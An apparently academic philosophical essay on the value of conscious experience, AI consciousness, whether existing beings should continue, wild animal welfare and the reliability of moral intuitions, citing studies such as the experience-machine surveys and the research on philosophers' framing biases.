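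Moore attacked the view with a passage from Plato. Socrates asks Protarchus whether he would like a life of the greatest pleasures, and Protarchus says he would need nothing else. Socrates then asks him to imagine that life without memory, knowledge or the ability to form true beliefs, so that he could not remember having been pleased or even know that he was pleased now. Socrates says this would be the life of an oyster, and Protarchus has no answer.

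Robert Nozick's experience machine, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), has been more influential. The machine gives people any experiences they like while they float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains, believing they are making a friend or writing a great novel. If only experience matters, plugging in would be best for anyone without dependents. Nozick expected most people to refuse, and for decades many philosophers regarded that as a refutation of hedonism. But the people in the tanks are fully conscious, so their case has no bearing on the experience requirement.

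Felipe De Brigard suspected that people refuse to enter the machine because they do not want to leave the life they know, whether or not it is real. In a 2010 study described in The Chronicle of Higher Education, he asked undergraduates to suppose that they had been in a machine all along and could now leave. He told some nothing about their real lives, others that they were really in a maximum-security prison, and others that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

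Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, tested Nozick's scenario and several variants on first-year students. In one variant, a stranger called Boris has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and nearly all his best times were in the machine. The students had to say which life would be better for Boris from now on. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, objected that people could value reality and still think so much extra pleasure outweighs it. Rowland therefore told a new group that Boris would be equally happy either way. Weijers (2019), in *There's No Place Like Home*, surveyed people about what they would choose for their own lives, and told some of them that all their family and friends had already moved into machines of their own.

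| Choice | Participants | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Enter Nozick's machine (Weijers) | 79 | 16% |
| Stay in, or leave for an unknown real life (De Brigard) | 24 | 46% |
| Stay in, or leave for prison (De Brigard) | 24 | 87% |
| Stay in, or leave for Monaco (De Brigard) | 24 | 50% |
| Boris, happier in the machine (Weijers) | 77 | 55% |
| Boris, equally happy either way (Rowland) | 81 | 10% |
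| Enter a machine (Weijers, later survey) | 140 | 42% |
| Enter a machine after family and friends have done so (Weijers, later survey) | 101 | 68% |

If people cared about reality above all, those who thought they were already in the machine should have been eager to leave. De Brigard attributed their reluctance to status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers, 2013) gives an everyday example in which researchers rewarded students at random with a mug or a chocolate bar, and only about one in ten accepted an offer to swap.

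The bias seems to explain part of the result. In Weijers's experiments with students, support for the machine was about 40 percentage points higher for Boris than in Nozick's scenario. Making neither life the status quo accounted for 12 points. Choosing for a stranger, which may weaken the same bias, accounted for another 12. The other 16 came from removing distractions, such as doubts about whether the machine would work. Basil Smith argued that people who leave a machine lose everyone they know, and that wanting to keep one's friends is not irrational. Weijers's later survey supports Smith, since many more people were willing to enter a machine when their friends would no longer be outside.

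Rowland's result is the most damaging to the experience-only view. Of 81 people, 73 chose reality for Boris, and seven of the other eight had apparently ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant. Rowland did not let people answer that it made no difference, but only one of the 73 expressed that view when explaining the choice. A hedonist can reply that when two lives are equally pleasant, even a slight preference for reality or a lingering suspicion of the machine will decide the choice. Such suspicions are common. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports that about a third of those who refused Nozick's machine in Weijers's study gave reasons that the story had ruled out, and that philosophers in another study were about as prone to such mistakes as everyone else.

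Most people, then, think that something besides experience is good for them, but many would give it up for enough pleasure or to keep their friends. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, goes further and points to users of virtual worlds who find meaning there. The samples are small, and opinion polls cannot settle what is valuable. Still, these findings give the delegates a reason not to move everybody into pleasant simulations, and no reason to replace people with machines that feel nothing.

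### If consciousness is not what it seems

The argument so far relies on the assumption that people know what their own experience is like, which illusionists deny. Strong illusionists think phenomenal consciousness, the "something it is like" to taste coffee or feel a pain, only seems to exist. Weak illusionists think it exists but lacks some of the features it appears to have, such as being more than a physical process.

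In *Ethics without sentience*, François Kammerer starts from materialism, the view that minds consist entirely of ordinary physical processes. Consciousness does not seem to be a physical process, so a materialist has to conclude either that it does not exist or that introspection misrepresents it. Kammerer argues that either conclusion undermines the special moral importance of consciousness. If consciousness does not exist, it cannot make anything good or bad.

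Even if consciousness exists, introspection may misrepresent it. People are sure that pain is bad because they seem to see this directly when they attend to pain. But if introspection is wrong about what pain is, it may also be wrong about how much pain matters. Physical processes also tend to have blurred edges. Several slightly different brain processes might be equally good candidates for being consciousness, so there may be no fact about whether an octopus has it. Kammerer doubts that such a property could mark a sharp line between creatures that matter greatly and those that hardly matter. He compares the role of consciousness in ethics to that of the will of God, which people agreed they must obey while disagreeing about what it was.

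Kammerer thinks animal ethics can survive without appealing to consciousness, but that nobody should look for another single property to divide creatures into two classes. Leonard Dung has defended the importance of consciousness against him, and *Sentientism still under threat* (Kammerer 2024) responds. The argument from introspection seems weaker than the one from blurred edges. People knew that water quenches thirst long before they knew what it was made of, and they may likewise be right that pain is bad while being wrong about its nature. This defence fails only if pain's badness depends on the features that introspection gets wrong. The blurred edges are a real difficulty, but they leave some cases clear, since a person with toothache is in pain wherever the boundary falls.

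If strong illusionism is true, a constitutional clause protecting "phenomenal consciousness" protects nothing. The delegates would do better to protect the beings and states people refer to when they talk about pain, joy or the taste of coffee, whatever those turn out to be. If Kammerer is right, they should also be slower to assume that a society of unfeeling machines would have no value, because the machines might differ from people only in degree.

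### Looking for consciousness

To protect experience, the delegates need to know where it is. Two leading theories give different answers. According to global neuronal workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, with the prefrontal cortex playing a large part. A computer with the right program could presumably broadcast information this way too. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how strongly the parts of a physical system affect one another. Its supporters place human consciousness mainly towards the back of the brain, and they think ordinary digital computers have next to none, whatever program they run.

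*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025, *Nature*) reports a direct test of the two theories by the Cogitate Consortium, a group of laboratories committed to neither. Supporters of both theories helped design the experiment and stated in advance which results would count against their theory. The researchers showed 256 people clearly visible pictures, such as faces and objects, for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. They recorded brain activity with functional MRI, with magnetic sensors outside the head, and with electrodes inside the skulls of patients who already had them for medical reasons.

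Workspace theorists had predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when a picture appeared and another when it vanished. The researchers generally did not find the second burst. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026) explains that the measurements were probably sensitive enough to detect one, because the same prefrontal sites responded strongly when pictures appeared, and other areas responded when they vanished. Integrated information theorists had predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay active and synchronized with one another for as long as the picture was visible. Some of these areas did stay active, but the researchers did not find the lasting synchrony. The consortium declined to name a winner. Workspace theorists have since published their own interpretation of the data.

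Neither theory has been ruled out, but neither is reliable enough to decide what happens to a solar system. The experiment could not have settled the question about machines anyway, because all its participants were conscious humans looking at things they could see. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) sets out plans to test the same theories in mice and non-human primates, which will cover more kinds of brains but still no machines.

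The most developed method for assessing consciousness in AI systems is a checklist. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues drew 14 indicators from several scientific theories. One is a workspace of limited capacity that makes its contents available to the rest of the system. They judged that no AI system of the time was a strong candidate for consciousness, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one with many of the indicators. Butlin, Long and a larger group refined the approach in 2025. The approach assumes that the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness, which integrated information theorists reject. The indicators also depend on the theories behind them. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* points out that some other theories share the prefrontal prediction that failed in the Cogitate experiment, so the failure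 affects them too.

We can't learn much about whether language models have feelings by asking them. They learn from an enormous amount of human writing about feelings, so they can describe a headache fluently whether or not they feel pain. Developers can also train them to claim or deny feelings, in which case their answers are not evidence either way.

### Two ways to be wrong

The delegates could give the future to minds that feel nothing, or they could mistreat and discard minds that feel. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom discuss a similar pair of dangers in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*. Digital minds might be easy to copy and able to benefit greatly from very few resources, so ignoring their interests could be a moral catastrophe. But if every copy had the same claim on resources as a person, there might soon be little left for people. Xiao (2026) describes the same tension in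 current research on AI welfare, where some urge institutions to prepare for digital suffering and others worry that granting machines rights would come at the expense of human needs.

Suppose the delegates have 100 solar systems to settle. People would make each system worth 1 unit. Digital minds would make each worth 5 if they can feel and nothing if they cannot, and the delegates think there is a 30% chance that they can. Settling people in all 100 systems is worth 100 units, while settling digital minds in all of them is worth 150 on average. Delegates who look only at averages will therefore choose digital minds and accept a 70% chance that all 100 systems will be worth nothing.

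They could instead wait for a reliable test of consciousness, then settle digital minds if the test was positive and people if it was negative. This is worth 0.3 × 500 + 0.7 × 100 = 220 on average, which is 70 more than the best choice today, before subtracting whatever value is lost through the delay. If no such test will ever exist, waiting gains them nothing. They could then give half the systems to digital minds and half to people, which is worth 125 on average and never less than 50.

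The example leaves out suffering. If the digital minds can feel, they may be miserable, and billions of them might be working for people who regard them as tools. Switching off such a mind is not always final, since its owners could keep a complete copy and restart it later. Storing a mind that might feel, instead of discarding it, therefore has little downside, at least if it feels nothing while stored. But nobody can undo pain that a mind has already felt, so the delegates should be slow to create large numbers of minds whose capacity for suffering is unknown, even if they intend to look after them.

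A future in which unfeeling machines held all the power would be the hardest to recover from, because nobody in it would mind. To avoid this, the delegates need to keep a large population of beings who are almost certainly conscious, which for now means humans and other animals with similar brains, and leave some of the humans enough authority to change course. These beings are also the only good evidence scientists have about consciousness. If everyone moved into computers because of a mistaken theory, the copies would report that all was well, and no living brains would remain for comparison. Keeping such beings does not by itself require keeping the ones alive today, since others like them could take their place.

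## Does it matter that today's sentient beings and their kinds continue?

A future could be full of joy and contain no people, dogs or whales. Suppose the delegates learn that their machines can feel and are happier than any animal. They could then stop every creature from breeding and let the machines take over as the last creatures died. The value of conscious experience would give the delegates no reason to hold back, since there would be more good experience than before. If something would still be lost, then today's sentient beings, or the kinds they belong to, must have a value that happier substitutes cannot replace.

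### Ten beings or ten others

Suppose there is room for only ten beings, and the ten now alive can each expect 5 units of welfare from the rest of their lives. The delegates can leave them alone, or kill them painlessly in their sleep and create ten others who will get 8 units each.

On the total view, one outcome is better than another if it contains more welfare, whoever has it. Leaving the ten alone gives 50 and replacing them gives 80, so replacement is better by 30. Someone who thinks existing beings have claims of their own will instead conclude that replacement harms the first ten, who lose 50 between them, and makes nobody better off. The newcomers would enjoy their 80, but if the delegates had never created them, they would not have existed to miss it.

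The example excludes the fear and grief that killing usually causes, and any error about who will be happier, so defenders of the total view cannot cite these as reasons against replacement. They have a stronger argument in a different case. Suppose the ten are about to die of old age whatever happens, and the delegates choose only whether their successors will have 5 units each or 8. Almost everyone would choose 8, even if the choice also determined which individuals came to exist, so that none of them was better off. The welfare of beings who do not exist yet must therefore count for something. But a person can use totals to choose between possible successors and still refuse to kill anyone to make room for them.

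### Reasons to keep what already exists

If you pick up a $10 bill that a stranger dropped, and one of your own blows away and lands in the stranger's hands, neither of you has anything to regret. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, uses this example to show how people differ from banknotes. People, and perhaps all sentient beings, are worth caring about for their own sakes. Caring about someone means wanting things to go well for that individual, and living on is usually better for them than dying. Someone else's welfare does not make up for their loss. Nebel also relies on the principle that it is never better for someone to come into existence than never to exist, which many philosophers accept and others dispute.

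The political philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a broader view that also covers works of art and old colleges. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, described a bias towards keeping valuable things, even when something more valuable could replace them. He thought that anyone who happily destroys a fine statue to make a slightly better one values the first only for the beauty it contains. The bias has limits. Bader (2013), in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of Cohen's book of the same name, treats it as a bonus for whatever already exists. With a bonus of 4, each of the ten beings counts for 9 and should stay, but with a bonus of 2, each counts for only 7 and the newcomers should replace them.

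Bader points out that the newcomers would also get a bonus once they existed. With a bonus of 4, each would count for 12, so the delegates should oppose the replacement beforehand and welcome it afterwards. Bader suggests that existing things have a status others must respect, which is different from having extra value.

Nebel doubts that a thing deserves protection merely because it exists. Nobody clings to a pleasant sensation when a better one is available. Or suppose scholars could exchange a fake second book of Aristotle's *Poetics*, written by Averroes, for the lost original. They would have good reason to do so, but Cohen's principle gives them reason to keep the fake, because it is the one that exists. Other philosophers explain Cohen's examples without his principle. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, says people grow attached to the things in their lives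 and are hurt when these attachments are broken. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, says someone who judges acts only by their results can count a thing's history as part of its value. Quigley's explanation gives no reason to protect a beetle that nobody has noticed, and Sass's gives one only if the beetle's evolutionary history counts as part of its value.

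Nebel's account seems right about the ten beings, because they have something to lose. It is much less clear whether a species or a forest can lose anything in this sense. Nebel is inclined to think that things can go well or badly for an ecosystem, but does not insist on it.

Another reason for continuity, which even a defender of the total view can accept, is that living beings may know, or show by how they live, something about value that no record contains. Westeren describes some poplars near Oxford whose felling the poet Gerard Manley Hopkins mourned, writing "After-comers cannot guess the beauty been". People have replanted the trees twice since, so walkers can enjoy both the poplars and the poem, but nobody can ask Hopkins whether the new trees make up for the old ones. A record is useful mainly for questions its makers thought of. If elephants still exist, the delegates' successors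 can find out whether an elephant would rather have company or more space by offering it the choice.

This is a reason to keep some members of each kind in conditions where they can show what they care about, but it doesn't justify keeping all of them. The reason would be weaker if people could wake a stored mind and question it.

### Lives that may be bad for those who live them

The lives discussed so far have been good. If the ten beings had a welfare of −5 each, the total view would favour replacing them with nothing, which would raise total welfare by 50. Nebel's principle would not protect them, because living on would be bad for them, and Cohen's covers only things that have value. If most sentient lives are like this, the case for continuity rests almost entirely on what others might learn from keeping a few.

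The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued in 1995 that there is probably more suffering than enjoyment in nature. Horta (2010), in *Debunking the Idyllic View of Natural Processes*, bases a similar argument on how animals reproduce. Ecologists often describe the growth of a population with this equation:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

Here N is the number of animals, r is how fast they can multiply, and K is the number their habitat can support. Once N reaches K, growth stops, however many young the animals have. A bullfrog lays between 6,000 and 20,000 eggs, and in a stable population only about two of a pair's offspring live to replace them. The rest die early, many because they starve or are eaten, and some can already suffer by then. Most animals are small and belong to species that breed more like bullfrogs than like the adult tigers and elephants people tend to picture when they think of wild animals.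 Horta concludes that suffering far exceeds happiness in nature.

Ng had also offered a mathematical argument, but it contained an error. Groff and Ng (2019), in *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?*, corrected it and found that the result could go either way. In their model, feelings use up resources, and spending more on them brings diminishing returns. Natural selection makes success as pleasant and failure as painful as an animal's limited budget allows. If n animals fail for each one that succeeds, and k measures how much feeling an animal can afford, the version they work through gives:

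enjoyment per success = ln[(n + 1)(k + 1) / 2]

suffering per failure = ln[(n + 1)(k + 1) / (2n)]

Suppose 100 animals fail for each one that succeeds. If k is 1, each failure brings 0.01 units of suffering, or 1 unit in all, compared with 4.6 units of enjoyment for the survivor. If k is 2, each failure brings 0.42 units of suffering, or about 42 in all, compared with 5.0 units of enjoyment. Frequent pain uses more resources in total, so evolution makes it milder, but in animals with more intense feelings, total suffering may still exceed enjoyment.

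Gloor (2026), in *Don’t overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing arguments*, warns against taking much comfort from this. Most baby sea turtles die young, but survivors will need their limbs for another 50 to 80 years, so they benefit from a strong sense of pain, and it will not evolve to start only after the dangerous early stage. Hunger cannot fade just because it is common, since an animal that got used to it would stop looking for food. Animals can also suffer for years from arthritis or internal parasites, because pain that does little to prevent breeding is under little selection pressure to disappear.

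Browning and Veit (2023), in *Positive Wild Animal Welfare*, challenge Horta's conclusion more directly. Most predators kill quickly, and shock may dull the pain. Rats exposed to a cat become less sensitive to pain, and a drug that blocks the body's own opioids reverses the effect. Browning and Veit also think pessimists count hunger but overlook the pleasures of eating, play, song and company, and perhaps a mild enjoyment of simply being alive.

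Browning and Veit apply this to one of Horta's examples, the Atlantic cod, which can produce two million eggs. Suppose that one egg in ten hatches, that the young have a tenth of an adult's sentience, and that each suffers for ten seconds before dying. This adds up to 200,000 seconds, or 2.3 days, of suffering. Two of the offspring survive and live for 16 years each. Even if their lives are barely positive, at 0.1 on a scale where the suffering of the young is −100, their happiness outweighs that suffering. Browning and Veit put the ratio at over eight to one, but their figures give about five to one.

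But if the young take a minute to die instead of ten seconds, there is more suffering than happiness. If the survivors' lives are also worth 1 instead of 0.1, happiness again outweighs suffering by about eight to one. Nobody has measured any of these quantities, and Browning and Veit say that until scientists can assess welfare in the wild, people in this debate will only be trading intuitions.

Nobody knows whether most wild animals have lives worth living. With that unknown, people shouldn't wipe them out, which would be irreversible, or spread them to other planets. Gloor adds that even people who think wild animals' lives are good on balance should be able to find better uses for space than filling it with wild ecosystems. If the pessimists are right, animals will keep suffering while people find out. But raising the welfare of ten animals from −5 to 5 each adds 100 units, while ending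 their lives adds only 50, so even pessimists should prefer improvement where it is possible.

People have far more control over the lives of farmed animals. *Forecasting farmed animal numbers in 2033*, a report by Rethink Priorities, estimates that the industry slaughtered around 1.6 trillion animals in 2023 and could slaughter almost 6 trillion in 2033, counting only fish, shrimp, two groups of insects, and chickens raised for meat. The number of chickens might grow by 15%, shrimp by 73% and insects by over 900%, which would make invertebrates 95% of the total. The number of slaughtered animals that can suffer therefore depends largely on whether insects and shrimp can. The numbers are large even without them. Our World in Data's *How many animals get slaughtered every day* puts the daily average at about 202 million chickens and 900,000 cows. Green Queen reports an estimate that 74% of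 farmed land animals live on factory farms.

Chickens are in no danger of extinction. When a farmer slaughters a flock and buys another, the new birds are no happier than the old ones. Promising to keep as many sentient beings as there are today would mean keeping factory farms, even if life on them is as bad as their critics think. The delegates could let these populations shrink a great deal without losing any kind of animal.

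### An individual, a population, a species, an ecosystem

Delegates who agree to "keep the wolves" may have very different things in mind.

| What they keep | What they have to do | What they may still allow |
|---|---|---|
| Every living wolf | Feed it, treat its illnesses and keep it from harm | Wolves stop breeding |
| The wolves of one forest | Make sure that they go on breeding there | Every wolf now alive dies |
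| The species | Keep enough breeding wolves somewhere | The forest loses its wolves |
| The forest ecosystem | Keep its plants, prey and predators interacting | Another predator takes the wolf's place |

These policies often conflict. Wolves kill deer in a working forest ecosystem, so nobody can keep the ecosystem and also protect every deer. Horta points out that some people value ecosystems or biodiversity regardless of whether the animals are happy. Deciding to keep a population also does not settle how large it should be. Wild Animal Initiative's *Core Concepts* suggests that reducing a population below the number its habitat can support might improve the animals' welfare.

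The reasons for continuity support different policies. The claims of existing beings are a reason to protect individuals, but they do not require anyone to breed successors. Cohen's principle could apply to a species or an ecosystem as well as to a single wolf. To go on learning from wolves, people need a breeding population, and probably some of the forest too. For humans, meeting the claims of existing beings would mean securing a long and happy life for everyone now alive, but humanity could then end with them. Delegates who find that unacceptable must think the human species matters too, or that future people do.

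### Guaranteeing a place or a say

*Sanctuary for Humans*, a short online essay, proposes reserving the Earth or the solar system forever for the humans who are alive when advanced AI arrives. This is partly meant to improve their judgement, because people choosing between a future of biological humans and one full of digital or stranger minds will find it hard to reason "with a gun pointed at" their heads. Once they know they are safe, they can consider the rest of the universe on its merits. At worst, the guarantee would put one star system, out of perhaps a septillion (10^24), to less than its best use.

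This removes most of the conflict in the example of the ten beings. If there is room for twenty, the delegates can keep the ten at 5 and add ten at 8, for a total of 130. Twenty at 8 would still be better on the total view, at 160, but in a universe that large the loss from one sanctuary is negligible.

A reader of the essay objected that humanity could survive without keeping control of the future. The people in the sanctuary might live well while others decided everything outside it, including whether to keep honouring the guarantee. Anyone who foresees this will still feel threatened. The proposal also reserves the sanctuary for humans, so it does nothing for other animals. A sanctuary seems well worth what it would take to provide, but its inhabitants would need some power to defend it.

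Another proposal, in Moret's *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, would give every sentient being a say, including animals and digital minds. It adapts coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea that a superintelligent AI should do what humans would agree they wanted if they knew more, thought faster and had grown up farther together. The AI would model each mind in detail, work out what that mind would want after these improvements, and act on the wishes that fit together. The improvements would be made only to the models, so the animals themselves would stay as they were.

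Moret compares leaving animals out to consulting only men, or only the chief executive of the company that built the AI. Those left out would depend on how much the group consulted cared about them, and the way people treat farmed animals gives little reason to expect that they would care enough. New beings would have a say as soon as they existed, but not before. Otherwise the AI could create huge numbers of easily satisfied minds and serve them instead of everyone else.

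Some critics worry that predators would vote for hunting. Moret replies that their prey's wish not to suffer would count heavily against it. Moret admits that nobody knows what a squirrel would want if it could reason like a philosopher, but does not think this justifies leaving squirrels out. Yet the more the AI has to add to the squirrel's mind, the more the answer depends on those additions rather than on the squirrel. Moret also accepts that a plan that almost succeeds could turn out worse than a cruder one. For example, an AI designed to care about digital minds might create vast numbers of them and then misjudge their suffering.

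Having a say does not guarantee anyone's survival either. If the improved models agreed that happier beings should replace the present ones, the AI would replace them. Moret thinks this very unlikely and says nobody seriously defends such a view. But the total view implies it whenever the newcomers would be happier and there is no room for both. Delegates who want today's beings to live on should therefore guarantee that separately, whatever method they use to combine everyone's wishes.

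## Are present moral intuitions evidence about value?

Most people dislike the idea of killing ten contented beings in their sleep to make room for ten happier ones. They reject it before they have an argument, and many still reject it after seeing that total happiness would rise. The objections to a world of unfeeling machines and to Nozick's tank also rely on reactions like this. If the delegates bred this reaction out of their descendants, they might be destroying evidence about value or only removing a prejudice. Which of these is true depends on how moral intuitions are related to value, and philosophers have three main views about that.

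Realists think that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks of them. *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street 2006) gives the example of Hitler, who on this view was depraved even if everyone approved of him after any amount of reflection. If realists are right, intuitions might work a little like eyesight, and descendants who lacked a moral intuition would fail to notice a wrong that was still there.

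Constructivists think that people's attitudes partly determine the facts about value. Street describes a related account by Peter Railton, on which a person's own good is what she would want herself to want if she were fully informed. If a fully informed Ann would want herself to want a long life, then a long life is good for her, but it would stop being good for her if her attitudes changed deeply enough. On a view like this, the delegates might be changing what is wrong for their descendants rather than blinding them to anything.

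Expressivists think that someone who calls replacement wrong is expressing opposition to it, not describing a fact. On this view, the intuition is mainly evidence of what the speaker cares about, which later people may not share. The intuition can still matter to the delegates. Parents who hate cruelty don't want to raise children who enjoy it, and they don't need a theory of moral facts to feel that way.

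### Testing one judgement against another

Suppose the delegates need a rule for when the enforcing AI may kill one person to save five. They could use a method that John Rawls named reflective equilibrium, which starts from judgements about particular cases. In a case called Switch, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people, and someone can divert it onto a sidetrack where it will kill one. Most delegates approve of diverting it. In Push, the only way to stop the boxcar is to push a hiker with a heavy backpack in front of it. Most delegates disapprove of pushing the hiker.

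Next they look for a principle that fits both judgements. "Save as many people as possible" fits Switch but not Push, so they try the doctrine of double effect, according to which it is worse to use someone's death as a means of saving others than to cause it as a side effect. The hiker's body stops the boxcar in Push, whereas the five in Switch would survive even if the sidetrack were empty.

Then they try the principle on new cases. In Drop, someone pulls a lever that opens a trapdoor and drops a person into the boxcar's path. The doctrine treats Drop like Push, but some delegates mind Drop less. They can decide that it matters whether the killer touches the victim, that they were too lenient about Drop, or that the doctrine is wrong. They continue until their principles, their judgements about cases and their factual beliefs fit together.

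According to Street, it is widely agreed that the only method in ethics is to test some of our values against others. Realists think that people who use this method may end up with values that are consistent but mistaken. Some constructivists think that whatever values survive the testing are correct for those people because they survived. On either view, much of the result depends on the judgements people start with.

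### The argument from evolution

Street argues that realists have no right to trust those starting judgements. Her first premise is that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value. Nearly everywhere, people think they have reason to stay alive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should repay kindness. Hardly anyone thinks a favour is a reason to harm the person who did it, and ancestors who thought so would have left few descendants. Chimpanzees also seem inclined to help those who have groomed them or shared food with them. Street thinks selection influenced moral opinions indirectly, by shaping simpler inclinations, such as an urge to protect one's young, which then shaped the judgements that people later put into words. If humans had evolved more like lions, men might feel they ought to kill other men's infants, and women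 might not blame them for it.

The second premise is that realists must either deny or accept that this influence is connected with the independent moral truths they believe in.

Suppose moral realists deny that evolution's influence on people's values is related to moral truth. Then those values could match the truth only by luck, so most moral judgements are probably false. A realist may answer that reflection can correct the errors. Street replies that people reflect by judging some of their values in the light of others, so if evolution has distorted all of them, reflection relies on distorted values.

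Street argues that if realists instead accept a connection, they have to say that ancestors who grasped moral truths left more offspring because they grasped them. This is a scientific hypothesis, and she thinks a better one is that moral judgements helped people reproduce because of what they made people do, whether or not the judgements were true. For example, parents who think they ought to feed their children feed them, and so have more grandchildren. This explanation is simpler, since it needs no moral facts, and it makes clear where the advantage came from. It also accounts for inclinations that many people reject on reflection, such as the tendency to treat outsiders worse.

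Street concludes that realism is false, not that nothing matters. If value depends on people's attitudes, there are no independent truths about value that evolution could have led us to miss. She adds that all of this depends on the evolutionary story being roughly right.

Realists have replied to both halves of the dilemma. *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* (Artiga 2015) defends the hypothesis that evolution tracked moral truth and argues that the three main objections to it fail. *Reason monolithism* (2023) argues that T. M. Scanlon's form of realism needs no such tracking but faces a different version of the dilemma. Other realists identify goodness with some natural fact, which our ancestors could have noticed as they noticed fires and predators. Street thinks the problem then arises again, because people's evolved attitudes also influence which natural fact they identify with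 goodness.

Another reply seems to me too strong for the argument to defeat outright, so it deserves spelling out.

If survival is good, evolution would have led people to a true belief without anyone perceiving a moral fact, because creatures that valued survival tended to survive. Street can object that this assumes the goodness of survival, which is one of the judgements in dispute. But anyone who defends eyesight against a sceptic also has to rely on things they have seen. Realists can use this reply to defend keeping some of their intuitions, but not to work out which ones.

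The evolutionary argument also undermines some intuitions more than others. Natural selection easily explains why people favour their own children and group. It is harder to see how it would have produced the intuition that a hen's pain matters, or that a stranger's pain matters as much as a friend's.

The philosopher Michael Huemer, a realist, proposes trusting formal intuitions more than reactions to particular cases, which emotion, culture and biology can easily distort. Formal intuitions limit what a moral view can look like without specifying what is good or bad. One example is that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Tribal loyalty is unlikely to lead anyone to believe this if it is false. But the delegates couldn't use formal principles alone to work out whether pain is bad, since someone who wanted as much pain as possible could obey all of them,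 so they would still need the less reliable kind of intuition.

### Do experts have steadier intuitions?

If moral intuitions reliably detected value, people's judgments about two cases shouldn't depend on which one they saw first. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, tested this on 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each person rated two trolley problems, Switch and either Push or Drop, in random order, from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad).

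The participants then chose between two responses to a disaster, such as a disease expected to kill 800 people. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. Some participants read how many people would be saved and others read how many would die, though the outcomes were the same. Half of the participants also had to wait 15 seconds before each question and were told to consider other ways of describing the case.

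On average, people rated Switch 3.2 when they saw it first and 4.2 when they saw it second. The order also affected whether they gave both cases the same rating, and the wording affected whether they chose the gamble in the first disaster they read about.

| Group | Answer | One version | The other version |
|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | Same rating for Push and Switch | 24% (Switch first) | 45% (Push first) |
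| All participants | Same rating for Drop and Switch | 46% (Switch first) | 70% (Drop first) |
| Philosophy professors specialising in ethics | Same rating for both cases | 26% (Switch first) | 56% (Switch second) |
| Other philosophers | Same rating for both cases | 42% (Switch first) | 52% (Switch second) |
| Philosophers | Chose the gamble | 32% ("saved") | 79% ("die") |
| Other academics | Chose the gamble | 43% ("saved") | 83% ("die") |

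Philosophers were no steadier than other academics, and neither were the philosophers who said they were experts on these problems or already had a stable opinion. Being told to reflect roughly doubled the time people took but did not reduce the effects. The especially large shift among ethics specialists may be due to chance, since that comparison included only 99 of them.

The order in which philosophers read the cases also sometimes affected their views on general principles. In a 2012 study, Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that 62% or 46% of philosophers accepted the doctrine of double effect, depending on the order. That result did not recur in 2015, when the figures were 59% and 62%. But 32% of the philosophers who had read Drop said it was better to harm someone in a personal, face-to-face way, compared with 22% of those who had read Push. Neither principle is formal in Huemer's sense,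 so these results do not test his proposal.

Later evidence is more mixed. In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann tested five kinds of framing on moral philosophers and laypeople. In one scenario, a man on a pier can divert a shark from five swimmers towards a fisherman. Laypeople agreed more that he should do it when the question mentioned saving the five than when it mentioned killing the fisherman. Philosophers showed no significant effect there, but wording did sway them in a choice like the disease problem. Horvath and Wiegmann point out that nobody could have known in advance which biases philosophers would resist.

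Strong emotion probably does not fully explain order effects in moral judgement. *Sacrificing objects instead of persons* (2025) reports them even in dilemmas with little emotional force, though they disappeared or changed form when the thing sacrificed was an object. *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* reports that laypeople's ethical judgements can reverse when researchers ask for them differently, and warns against generalising about moral judgement from a single kind of task.

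Knobe (2025), in *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real*, accepts the framing results but challenges the usual conclusion that people's intuitions are unstable. Framing effects have replicated, unlike earlier findings such as that sitting at a dirty desk could change someone's moral judgements. Knobe suggests that a person's intuitions may each be stable but contradict one another. Someone can feel at once that the safe programme is right when the question is about saving people, that the gamble is right when it is about deaths, and that the wording can't matter.

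Knobe offers no new data, but his interpretation fits the disease problem well. It does not make the intuitions reliable, because contradictory intuitions cannot all be true. But it suggests that a single answer is a poor guide to what someone thinks, and that questioning the same person in several ways would reveal more.

### Agreement across countries

*Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) collected answers from 70,000 visitors to a website, with at least 200 from each country. The visitors judged Switch, Footbridge (a version of Push) and Loop, in which the diverted trolley kills a worker whose body stops it from reaching the five. Averaged over countries, 81% would sacrifice one person in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge. The order was the same in all 42 countries.

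People's willingness to sacrifice someone varied a good deal between countries, and was higher where it is easier to make new friends (the correlation for Switch was 0.67). Awad and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who endorsed such sacrifices seemed less trustworthy to others. Where friends are hard to replace, people may therefore avoid expressing that opinion, or even holding it. The sample was not representative, since about a third of the participants were young, college-educated men.

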